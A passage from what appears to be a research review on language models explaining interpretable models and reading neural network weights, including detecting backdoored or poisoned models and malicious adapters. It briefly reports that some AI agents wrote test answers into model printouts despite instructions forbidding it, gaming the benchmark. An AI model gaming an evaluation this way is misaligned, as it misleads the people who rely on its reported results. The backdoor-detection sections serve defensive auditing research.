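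TabPFN's low score is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues' printouts of the models ranged from complete tree diagrams and coefficient tables to rankings of the inputs by importance. No reader can work out a prediction from a ranking, so a low score can mean either that the printout was hard to use or that it lacked the information needed to answer.

This was clearer when GPT-5.4, a stricter reader, answered the questions instead of GPT-4o. Scores for the boosting machine and TabPFN fell to about zero, and those for gradient-boosted trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15, while those for small decision trees rose. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right by chance. The two readers still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 across 41 models. Claude Haiku 4.5,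 which was more lenient, had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o.

### Short printouts and what they leave out

The agents found they could raise a model's score by changing how it was printed. In eight of the ten agent-written models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the printing method separately from the predictor. The agents also limited the length of the printout in advance, for example by fixing the depth of a tree, keeping only a few inputs or reducing the model to one line. The printouts of existing models such as the boosting machine grow with the data, and they were among those GPT-4o understood worst.

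Some short printouts are complete, such as that of a four-leaf tree, which contains all three of the tree's splits. HingeEBM fits a formula made of straight lines and hinges, then adds a boosting machine that corrects the formula's errors, but HingeEBM's printout omits the boosting machine and reduces the hinges to a single slope for each input.

Singh and colleagues show what this does to a model fitted to data from

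y = 2·x0 + 0.5·x1 + f(x2) + noise

where f(x2) is 1.5·x2 when x2 is positive and 0.3·x2 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.97·x0 + 0.52·x1 + 1.54·x2 − 0.12

This is close for positive x2, but with x2 at −2 and the other inputs at zero, the printed equation gives −3.19, while the formula behind the data gives −0.6. The hidden boosting machine corrects for the bend, so the model's real output should be much closer to −0.6. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different kind of model.

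An explainer that reported this printout accurately would be wrong about the model. HingeEBM can still score 0.71 for readability because many of the questions use simple functions that leave little for the hidden part to correct. Its accuracy score measures the whole predictor on real datasets, where it came close to TabPFN, with an average rank of 0.19 against 0.16 (0 is best). The two scores therefore describe models fitted to different data, and a user who gets that accuracy on a real dataset may not get an equally faithful printout.

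A model called SmartAdditive shortens its printout less drastically. It replaces an input's learned curve with a coefficient only if a straight line reproduces at least 90% of the curve's variation, and otherwise prints the curve as a table. In the same example, it printed coefficients for x0 and x1 and a table for x2 that shows the bend. It scored 0.73 but predicted much less accurately than HingeEBM.

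In a few cases, agents wrote the answers to the questions into a model's printout, although their instructions forbade it. This happened especially in a run with Codex at its highest effort setting. These models scored well on the development questions and much worse on the held-out ones. After Singh and colleagues removed the suspicious models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.65, though removing the models with the largest gaps between the scores was bound to raise it.

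In a repeat of the search with GPT-5.4 as the reader from the start, the agents mostly arrived at variations on linear regression and small trees. The best of these scored 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for ordinary linear regression, so a cleverly designed printed form evidently helps less when the reader doesn't guess.

The new models did help with practical work. On BLADE, a set of 13 data-analysis problems with experts' solutions, four AI agents did better when they could use a package of the ten models. GPT-4o marked the analyses out of ten, and the average mark rose from 4.4 to 7.5 for the weakest agent and from 8.1 to 8.7 for the strongest. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. But BLADE's questions are about the data, so a high mark doesn't mean an agent described its fitted model faithfully.

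### Reading an additive model one curve at a time

The boosting machine's score of 0.49 is surprising because GPT-4 seemed to read the same kind of model well in two earlier papers. In those papers it read only one curve at a time, which may explain the difference.

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, used a model that predicts whether patients with pneumonia will die in hospital. Each of the model's curves is a series of flat steps, so a list of intervals and values describes it exactly. The whole model came to 43,592 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), too many for GPT-4 to take in at once, but the longest curve was only 2,345. GPT-4 therefore described each curve separately and then summarised the model from those descriptions. This works because the model adds the curves together,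 so no curve's effect depends on another input.

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could read such lists, using 31 curves from several datasets.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
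| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 often misread values on curves that needed many decimal places. It also wrongly claimed that nine of 50 other curves only rose or only fell, although most of the nine came close to doing so. Results from one language model may not hold for others, since someone who had tested only GPT-3.5 would have concluded that language models can't use printed curves at all.

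An explainer can read a value correctly and still misinterpret it. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. GPT-4 found the right interval, where the curve for age has a value of 0.29. It then converted 0.29 from log-odds to a probability and answered that the patient had a 57.2% chance of dying. Lengerich and colleagues count this answer as correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds. The patient's risk also depends on the intercept and the other inputs. If the average risk were 10%, adding 0.29 to the log-odds would raise it to about 13%.

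Lengerich and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations also depended on how high or low the curves were placed, even though moving one curve up and another down by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. When a curve had both positive and negative values, GPT-4 tended to describe which ranges added to the risk and which reduced it, and focused less on the curve's shape. People new to these plots did the same.

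### When prior knowledge overrides the printout

Explainers can also fall back on what they already know about a subject. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what was surprising about a pneumonia model without showing it the model. It listed five surprises, including a lower death rate among smokers, and scored how surprising each one was. GPT-4 replied that it couldn't see any graphs and offered only general advice.

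Bordt and colleagues altered the curves to test whether GPT-4 was using them. In a model of survival on the Titanic, being female added 1.397 to the log-odds of survival, which GPT-4 connected with the policy of "women and children first". When the researchers swapped the values for men and women, GPT-4 wrote that being male improved the chances of survival and called this counterintuitive. In a second test, they turned every curve in a model of iris flowers upside down, and GPT-4's summary again followed the altered model. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive, which seems right for two examples.

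A larger test found that explainers often don't follow such changes. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models tables of SHAP values and input values for 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' exam results. Each table covered the four inputs that contributed most to the prediction, and the language model had to turn it into a short narrative. The researchers then reversed the inputs' order of importance and flipped the sign of every SHAP value, so that a table might show that scoring goals reduced a team's chances of an award.

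With the original tables, the explainers got at most 4% of the signs wrong. With the altered tables, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave the original sign instead of the altered one for about 30% of inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25% and Mistral Large for 16%. In the student data, the explainers made this error most often for the number of classes a student had previously failed, where the altered sign was especially hard to justify.

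Even so, the explainers followed the false table most of the time. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to the errors, because it asked for a reason why each input had its effect. It is hard to give a sensible reason why goals would hurt a team, and reversing the sign avoids this problem. In the Titanic example, GPT-4 instead reported the effect and called it odd. A prompt that explicitly allows this might reduce the errors. The experiment used SHAP values, which describe single predictions, so the error rate could be different for a model's coefficients.

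Small language models may be worse at explaining such scores. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-scoring system in which a model with 2.7 billion parameters had to put into words how each factor affected an applicant's risk. The scores showed that one applicant's income and reason for borrowing lowered the risk, but the model wrote that they raised it, although the prompt had told it to translate the scores and not to draw its own conclusions. It made the same mistake every time because the system always picked the most likely next word.

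Sign errors are easy to detect when the SHAP table is available. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model, about 30 of which disagreed with their SHAP tables. A language model extracted the claims from each narrative, and a simple program compared them with the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote the faulty narratives using feedback that identified only which input had an error and whether the error was in the rank, sign or value. After two rounds, three narratives were still faulty, none with a wrong sign. These tables were genuine, however, so the explainer's background knowledge rarely conflicted with them.

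Background knowledge affects simulators as well as explainers. In experiments by Poché and colleagues, simulators judging film reviews gave the correct label almost every time, whatever explanation they received. Explanations made the clearest difference for labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the target model generally lowered its score.

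A model's printout is most useful for checking the model when it shows a rule nobody would expect, such as treating unconsciousness as a good sign in stroke patients. But an explainer is also most likely to misdescribe such a rule, by changing it to the expected one.

### How people read coefficients

People also do better with short printouts, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed in their apartment-price experiment. Its models predicted prices, so a coefficient translated directly into dollars. In a logistic regression, a coefficient changes the log-odds, and its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting probability.

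In the diabetes regression, raising glucose by 20 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the patient. The probability rises from 0.65 to 0.83 for the patient with glucose 150 and BMI 31, and from 0.05 to 0.12 for a patient with glucose 100 and BMI 20.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan could use a logistic regression's coefficients to predict how its output would change. The 36 people whose answers were analysed saw the coefficients of models with two input variables, along with one example input and its output. They had to say whether a change to that input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output would move by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could answer "don't know" to the second question.

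They answered the same questions about a simplified version of each model, which replaces the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line:

p = ½ + z / 5.2, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

Here z is the log-odds, and 5.2 is the rounded value that makes the line fit the curve best. In this version, raising glucose by 20 points adds 0.19 to the probability unless the result reaches 0 or 1.

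Most participants could tell the direction of the change for both versions, since the signs of the coefficients show it. When asked about the size of the change, participants most often answered "don't know" for the logistic regressions, and only a few answers were right. Most answers about the simplified models were right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points. Yet when Dervovic and colleagues asked which kind of model had been easier to use, participants most often said neither.

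The simplified model loses some faithfulness to the original, as HingeEBM's printout does. Any probability below about 7% becomes 0 and any above 93% becomes 1, so the patient with glucose 100 and BMI 20 would appear to have no risk. But Dervovic and colleagues propose making the predictions with the simplified model instead of the original, so that the coefficients describe exactly the model in use. The simplification barely affected how well the models separated good risks from bad ones across a range of public credit and bankruptcy datasets.

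Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell the participants what kind of model the coefficients came from, so the participants had to guess from three practice rounds how the numbers produced a probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experts can't work out a logistic regression. A language model that sees the words "logistic regression" above the weights also has the formula and only has to do the calculation.

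## Reading neural network weights as text

A regression's coefficients fit on one line, but even a small neural network can have thousands of weights, most of which mean little on their own. Doda and colleagues found that adding a perceptron's weights to the prompt helped 2024 language models only slightly. By late 2026, the strongest models could often name the task a network had learned by reading its printed weights, without running it. They inferred most of this from the network's outer layers and tended to fill in the rest from examples they already knew.

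### With and without tools

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it in ordinary English what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They called this *weight-space programming*. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises their results and repeats much of the study with Claude Opus 5.5. These are the original results on reading:

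| What Astra examined | What it had besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four game-playing networks | nothing | named all four games |
| Three small image generators | nothing | named the shape that each one draws |
| Three small language models without their first and last layers | Python | named the training language in six of six attempts and found the parts that copy earlier text |
| Pairs of language models, one of each pair trained to agree with the user | Python | picked the agreeable one in none of four attempts |
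| The same kind of pairs | Python, and attention patterns on texts it wrote | picked the agreeable one in all three pairs |

The post's title claims that language models can "natively" read weights. Critics soon objected that the word covered very different experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeats Matthew Honnibal's count of only three experiments that used raw weights alone. Astra could run Python in every experiment on a language model. In the last row of the table, it also saw how the models behaved on particular texts, which goes beyond reading weights. It found the agreeable model only with this extra information.

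Even in the game experiment, the prompt gave the numbers along with a description of what each group of inputs stood for, such as the player, moving objects, rewards or obstacles.

### Shuffling the weights

A language model could answer correctly by reading the weights, or by guessing well from the prompt and the size of the network. To tell these apart, Goworek and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the network's size and the numbers themselves but assigns them to the wrong connections, so a model that was only guessing would do just as well on the shuffled network.

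With the real weights, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. For the image generators, Astra was right nine times out of nine and Opus 5.5 eight times. With shuffled weights, both performed at chance level.

The control with shuffled weights also showed that some models were mostly guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 attempts with the real weights and in 4 of 14 with shuffled ones. Given shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, typically with 80% confidence. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, got 38% of the games right with real weights and 15% with shuffled ones, so it was getting some information from the weights, but not much. The ability to identify games from weights is also recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got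 28 of 29 right.

As another control, Kundu gave Opus 5.5 ten untrained networks, and it correctly recognised all of them as untrained. Kundu also reordered the hidden units, which leaves a network's function unchanged, and this made little difference to how well Opus 5.5 did. The reordering is a weak test of Opus 5.5, because most of its arguments relied on which inputs had large weights and which outputs they favoured, and Kundu left the inputs and outputs in place.

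Shuffling the weights disrupts the whole network at once, so a drop to chance performance shows that the reader used the weights, but not which ones or how closely it followed them.

### A map in the first layer

A reader can learn a lot about the game networks from the first layer alone. The board is encoded as a separate 10 × 10 grid for each kind of object, so every first-layer weight corresponds to a known square and kind of object. If the paddle never visits a square, that input stays at zero throughout training and its weights keep their small starting values, while the weights for squares it does visit grow. The first layer therefore becomes a rough map of where each kind of object has been.

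Goworek and colleagues credit Sean Goedecke with showing that a few lines of code turn these weights into a heatmap. People can then see the paddle along the bottom row in Breakout, or the maze in Pac-Man, without help from a language model.

To test whether Astra could read more than the map, they trained networks on Whac-A-Mole and two games of their own design, then asked about each network three times. Astra recovered the layout every time and named Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player hits a mole with the action that normally does nothing, which Astra described as an action to avoid.

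In one of the new games, a reversal of Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent through moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

Astra did better in one of its three attempts at the other new game, in which the player stays on the middle row and shoots up and down. It reasoned that "up" and "down" had strong weights although the player never left its row, so they must do something other than move the player. It concluded, with 64% confidence, that they fired at targets above and below. In the other two attempts, it treated the targets as things to catch.

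These descriptions would be of limited use to a simulator, which could locate the moles but would predict the wrong action when the player reached one.

### Reading or recognising

Kundu removed the spatial layout by training networks on the memory of an Atari console, which is a list of 128 bytes. Opus 5.5 named Pong and Freeway in five of five attempts and Breakout in four of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it picked out the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to memory maps it recalled from published sources, identifying, for example, the byte that holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them. Kundu points out that the model found the bytes by reading the weights but relied on recall to name them.

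Recall distorted the results more in a second experiment. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them all to eight inputs and four actions, so that the shape of the network would not reveal the task. LunarLander, one of the four tasks, happens to have exactly that shape, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then padded the networks to ten inputs and five actions, which turned out to match another known benchmark, and Opus 5.5 named that one in 21 of 28 attempts.

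The weights contained the information Opus 5.5 needed. A padded input is always zero, so its weights keep their starting values. In the second version, Opus 5.5 was right in all seven attempts that mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in the other 21.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested image classifiers, where the prompt gave less away. The networks had about 125,000 weights and took small colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Opus 5.5 received every weight as text, without tools or class names. It answered as follows:

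| Training images | Test accuracy of the network | Answer (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of animals and vehicles | 82% | CIFAR-10 (90% and 92%) |
| KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST, handwritten digits (80% and 85%) |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | CIFAKE, real and AI-generated photos (30%); Cats vs Dogs (35%) |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 (45%, 50% and 60%) |
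| SAT-6, satellite photos | 99.6% | animal photos like those in CIFAR-10 (70%) |

The question about the satellite network was worded differently, asking for a description of the images and making the name optional. This network was the most accurate of them all, but the better training didn't help. Opus 5.5 identified a feature that responded to dark green and correctly found that it favoured output 4, but called that output "frog" when it meant "trees".

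Yet many of the facts Opus 5.5 extracted were right. PyTorch, the software that trained the networks, keeps a running estimate of how much each channel varies. The estimate starts at 1, and each training update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. Opus 5.5 saw values near 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 in networks whose training had stopped very early, and inferred that they had taken about three training steps, when the actual number was exactly three.

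It also worked out that the KMNIST images were grey, although the prompt described them as colour. In a grey image, the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so training changes their weights by the same amount. Any differences between those weights must come from their random starting values, which PyTorch drew from between about −0.19 and 0.19. The differences can therefore be no larger than 0.385, and none were. This was good evidence but not proof, because the largest differences in two of the networks trained on colour photos of fast food were also just below the limit.

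So there is a strong case that language models can read facts out of raw weights. The shuffled game networks support it, and so does a Whac-A-Mole network that Goworek and colleagues had trained only briefly. It used just six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Astra couldn't have remembered this from somewhere else, since the network was new and the game normally has all nine. (It called the game a treasure hunt.)

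A control by Ahmed provides the best evidence against the stronger claim that language models follow how a network turns inputs into outputs. Ahmed rearranged the outputs of the CIFAR-10 network, moving the vehicles from their usual positions (0, 1, 8 and 9) to 2, 4, 5 and 7. This does not change how the network processes an image. Opus 5.5 still noticed that these four outputs belonged together, but it concluded that the classes were in the standard order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For instance, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse. A reader that traced the outputs back to the features in the images would not have needed the standard order to identify the classes.

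This was a single run, and nobody asked Opus 5.5 to calculate an output, so the evidence on tracing is indirect. In several sessions it reported looking closely at the outer layers and only sampling the middle ones, understandably, since it had 125,000 numbers and no calculator. Correctly naming a famous dataset is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Shuffling doesn't settle this, because Opus 5.5 also named CIFAR-10 for a shuffled CIFAR-10 network, although its confidence dropped to 45%.

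### Checking a network against written rules

Naming a network's task is a strange test of an explanation, because a hospital already knows what its models are for and needs to know where they go wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Opus 5.5 a written protocol and the weights of a network that was supposed to follow it, again without tools.

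The networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. They had eight inputs, such as dose limits and volumes, and most had only 433 weights and biases. The protocol has four rules, and if any of them applies, the request should go to a physicist. The researchers planted flaws through the training data in 18 networks:

- In 12 networks, one rule only ever applied together with another during training, so the network could ignore it.
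- In three networks, the threshold for the dose to the spinal cord was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose.
- In three networks, a narrow range of tumour volumes switched off the rule about missing structures.

Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold. It repaired all 16, changing a median of three numbers per network. Retraining on correctly labelled requests also worked but changed nearly every number.

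The flaws that it found were visible in individual hidden units. The spinal cord rule compares the dose limit in the request with the lowest dose that is achievable, called the floor. The networks divide doses by ten, so a hidden unit that makes this comparison computes roughly

w × (floor − limit) / 10 + b

For a positive w, it switches on when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w gray. If w is 1 and b is −0.3, the excess must pass 3 gray instead of 0, and a reader can find this flaw with one division. An ignored rule is even easier to spot, because the inputs that only that rule uses have unusually weak weights.

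For the same reason, the experiment gives little reason to use a language model. Nusrat and Nusrat, who knew what to look for, wrote a simple statistic for each type of flaw, and these statistics found the same flaws. In another comparison, Opus 5.5 did not see the weights but could test a network on up to 150 requests of its choice. It found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold faster this way than by reading the weights. Here the weights helped more with repair than with diagnosis.

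Opus 5.5 found only one of the three hidden triggers, although these are where access to the weights should in theory help most. The range of volumes that set them off was only 4 cc wide, out of a possible 320 cc, so most test requests would miss it, whereas the weights contain the trigger whether or not anyone tests for it. Opus 5.5 also judged only two of five healthy networks to be correct without the researchers having to press it for a final answer, so it was far from able to certify that a network was correct.

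### Spotting a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a trigger keyword would make them produce gibberish. They gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and asked which of the two was poisoned. Astra could open and search the files but could not run code.

Astra picked the right model in all ten attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. It was right in seven of ten when the poison came from extra training at the end, which is a harder case because the two models are almost identical. Random guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time.

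Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it noticed that the weights for some rarely used tokens had moved from their starting values in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and it took those tokens for the trigger. Their weights had probably moved because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary. In the second case, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

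The researchers also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. Two made a model lie or run a scam, and two gave it a harmless persona. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 comparisons, which is better than chance, though the comparisons reused the same four adapters. Astra couldn't explain what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter misbehaved only in response to a keyword, Astra did no better than chance, and in 64 attempts it never identified the keyword or the behaviour.

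A warning that one of two models looks odd could at least help an auditor decide which one to test first. But it explains almost nothing, because it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

### Calculating with the weights but not running the network

Language models do better when they can analyse the weights in Python, even if they can't run the network. In the most impressive example, Goworek and colleagues separately gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays Breakout, along with the rules of the game, and asked each for a Python program that plays the same way. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, a simulation accuracy of 100%, which few explanations reach.

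Both programs are also short enough to explain. Two hidden units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network has no connection to the bricks, so they don't affect its output. Both models could still reproduce the network's behaviour when the researchers left out the game's rules, so the result didn't depend on knowing the game.

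But Astra had written this network itself, one weight at a time. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. The weights into its second layer run from the hundreds up to 1,000, so the units there act like on/off switches. A network trained in the ordinary way uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, and spreads its behaviour over many units. The experiment shows that a language model can recover a program written into a network's weights, but not that it can do the same for a trained network, which may not contain such a program.

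Kundu removed the first and last layers of language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English, then gave the models to Opus 5.5 to analyse. In all 15 runs, Opus 5.5 used an existing interpretability method, multiplying weight matrices, to find the component that copies earlier text. But it also answered "English" in all 15 runs, whatever the training text. It gave this answer for the Python model even after estimating that the model regularly used about 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two.

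Opus 5.5 did better than Astra at picking out the model that agrees with the user, with six correct answers in six runs. Kundu had also supplied the vocabulary and its weights, which let Opus 5.5 calculate how strongly each component copied answer labels such as "A" or "B". There were only three pairs of models, so this is weaker evidence than six correct answers might suggest. Opus 5.5's explanations were also less reliable than its choice of model. Kundu checked whether the components it named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. None of the components named from the weights passed this check, but all six did when Opus 5.5 could look at attention patterns.

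*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this kind of access. Agents can do calculations on the weights, while a monitor watches for attempts to run the network. The ten reading tasks include identifying what a small network was trained on and what a language model learned from extra training. On these tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.74 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.47. These scores are lower bounds, because flagged results count as zero until someone reviews them. The tasks don't measure whether an agent would have done better by looking at the network's outputs instead.

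### Models trained to read weights

General-purpose models have had little training in reading weights, and text is an awkward format for weights. In Kundu's prompts, each weight took between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights and gave it the weights directly rather than as text.

The researchers use a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters as the reader. The target models are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with about 2,000 weights each, and they sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The researchers cut each weight matrix into rows of eight or 16 numbers. A learned layer converts each row into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the format in which Qwen represents a token. A second vector marks which matrix the row came from. Qwen then receives these "weight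 tokens" followed by a question in English.

The researchers first tested whether Qwen could learn to calculate with weights at all. They trained it to multiply a weight matrix W by a list of numbers h and pick the largest result. Its accuracy stayed at chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. It never learned the task without the vectors that mark the matrices.

Next they asked for a whole block of the network in one pass:

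output = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

GELU is a fixed curve that plays the same role as tanh in the diabetes network. Qwen's accuracy stopped rising at 45%. The researchers traced this to the "h +" at the start, which let Qwen ignore both weight matrices and use only h. A classifier that does this gets 45.1% right.

Kabra and colleagues solved this by splitting up the work. Qwen runs five times for each prediction, each time multiplying by one weight matrix, and ordinary code does everything else, including the curves and the additions. The predictions were right 99% of the time on networks that Qwen had never seen. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the code could have done the multiplications too, and more reliably. Their result matters because it shows that Qwen could use the weights in a single step, and that what it couldn't learn was to chain several steps together in one pass.

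They then trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention weights. The networks used for training had harmless defects but no backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a certain output. The researchers tested whether the reader's answers could still reveal backdoors. They combined 13 of the answers into one suspicion score and measured how often a network with a backdoor scored higher than a clean one, where chance is 0.5.

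| Backdoor | Best simple statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Faint trigger in the first position | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The simple-statistic column shows a measure of attention-weight strength, the better overall of two such statistics. It did slightly better than the reader on the kind of backdoor it suits but failed on two others, while the reader did reasonably well on all four. In a separate test with only the standard backdoor, the reader averaged 0.93. At the setting that caught 94% of those backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, there would be about 21 false alarms for every backdoor caught.

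When Kabra and colleagues started the reader's training from the model that had learned to simulate networks using their weights, its score across all four kinds of backdoor fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Its score on the standard backdoor rose to 0.97, but it got much worse at faint triggers and triggers in the last position. They didn't test whether a small classifier trained on the same networks would do as well as a language model. The reader only chooses from a fixed set of short answers, so it makes little use of its ability to write.

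Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel, Kim, Shavit and Wang, 2025) trains models to describe in ordinary language how extra training has changed their own weights. Kabra and colleagues note that this method needs the original model for comparison, whereas their reader can examine a network on its own. The method also relies on the changed model's account of itself, which is a drawback for an auditor who suspects that the extra training has made the model dishonest.

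## Experiments that separate seeing the weights from being able to compute

The language models that benefited most from seeing a network's weights could usually also run Python, so being able to calculate may have helped them more than the weights did. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested the two effects separately. They gave GPT-6 Astra small networks in three ways: with the weights in the prompt and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights, and with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. Without tools, Astra became unreliable at a few thousand weights. With a calculator, it succeeded at every size up to 38,401 weights, and it did just as well when it couldn't see the weights.

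### Planting a relationship and measuring whether Astra finds it

The networks predict whether a patient with a burst aneurysm in the brain will die within a month. Liu and Yang simulated the patients, so they knew exactly which relationships the data contained. Most networks had 20 inputs: ten clinical ones, such as age and hypertension, and ten invented laboratory values, l1 to l10, each between 0 and 10. The laboratory values have no medical meaning, so Astra could not guess their effects from what it knew about medicine. In some sets of patients, one of these terms contributed to the log-odds of death:

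threshold: 0.9 × max(l3 − 6, 0)

interaction: 1.6 × σ(l5) × σ(l8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The threshold term is a hinge at l3 = 6. The curve σ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as its input passes 5, so the interaction adds about 1.6 when l5 and l8 are both high and very little when either is low. Other sets of patients had a half-strength planted term or none. Networks trained without a planted term are *null networks*, which test whether Astra reports relationships that aren't there.

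Astra had to explain each network and write a surrogate for it using straight-line terms, hinges and products of two inputs. A script then measured the strength of the planted relationship in both the network and the surrogate. For the threshold, strength is the effect of raising l3 from 5 to 9 minus the effect of raising it from 1 to 5. For the interaction, it is the effect of raising l5 from 2 to 8 when l8 is 8, minus the same effect when l8 is 2. The *strength ratio* is the surrogate's strength divided by the network's, and a relationship counts as recovered if the ratio is at least 0.5.

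Suppose the threshold has a strength of 2.4 in the network, and Astra's surrogate contains 0.5 × max(l3 − 5, 0). The surrogate's strength is 2.0, so the ratio is 0.83 and the relationship counts as recovered. A surrogate with the straight line 0.3 × l3 would score zero, because it rises by 1.2 over each range.

This rule is lenient because it has no upper limit and doesn't check where the surrogate puts the threshold. Liu and Yang therefore also report the R² of the whole surrogate. On a null network, they count a false alarm if the surrogate strength is 0.5 or more at either of the two places where a relationship might have been.

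### Results by size and access

Each cell gives the number of runs that recovered the relationship, with the range of strength ratios in brackets. A dash means Liu and Yang did not test that combination.

| Weights | Planted relationship | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Threshold | 3 of 3 (0.89–0.91) | – | – |
| 353 | Interaction | 3 of 3 (0.56–0.81) | 3 of 3 (0.85–1.03) | – |
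| 353 | Threshold, half strength | 3 of 3 (0.96–1.07) | – | – |
| 353 | Interaction, half strength | 3 of 3 (0.65–0.70) | – | – |
| 1,217 | Threshold | 2 of 3 (0.44–1.69) | – | – |
| 1,217 | Interaction | 3 of 3 (0.51–0.66) | – | – |
| 2,817 | Threshold | – | 3 of 3 (1.06–1.11) | – |
| 2,817 | Interaction | – | 3 of 3 (0.94–1.01) | – |
| 3,457 | Threshold | 3 of 3 (0.52–1.43) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.03) | 3 of 3 (1.03–1.07) |
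| 3,457 | Interaction | 1 of 3 (0.00–2.39) | 3 of 3 (0.97–1.03) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.10) |
| 11,009 | Threshold | – | 3 of 3 (1.01–1.03) | – |
| 11,009 | Interaction | – | 3 of 3 (1.07) | – |
| 38,401 | Threshold | – | 3 of 3 (1.00–1.02) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.04) |
| 38,401 | Interaction | – | 3 of 3 (0.98–1.08) | 3 of 3 (0.97) |

Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs at 353 weights, including the half-strength versions. At 3,457 weights it recovered the interaction only once, and that run was hardly a success. It was the only one of the three with a ratio above 0.5, so its ratio must be 2.39, meaning the surrogate more than doubled the interaction. None of the three surrogates had an R² above 0.39.

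Depth was probably an obstacle as well as size. The weight counts are consistent with a single hidden layer of 16 units in the 353-weight networks and two hidden layers in those with 1,217 and 3,457 weights. With one hidden layer, a reader can work out what each unit adds to the output and sum the results, but a second layer makes this harder because each of its units depends on all the units in the first. The table can't separate the effects of size and depth.

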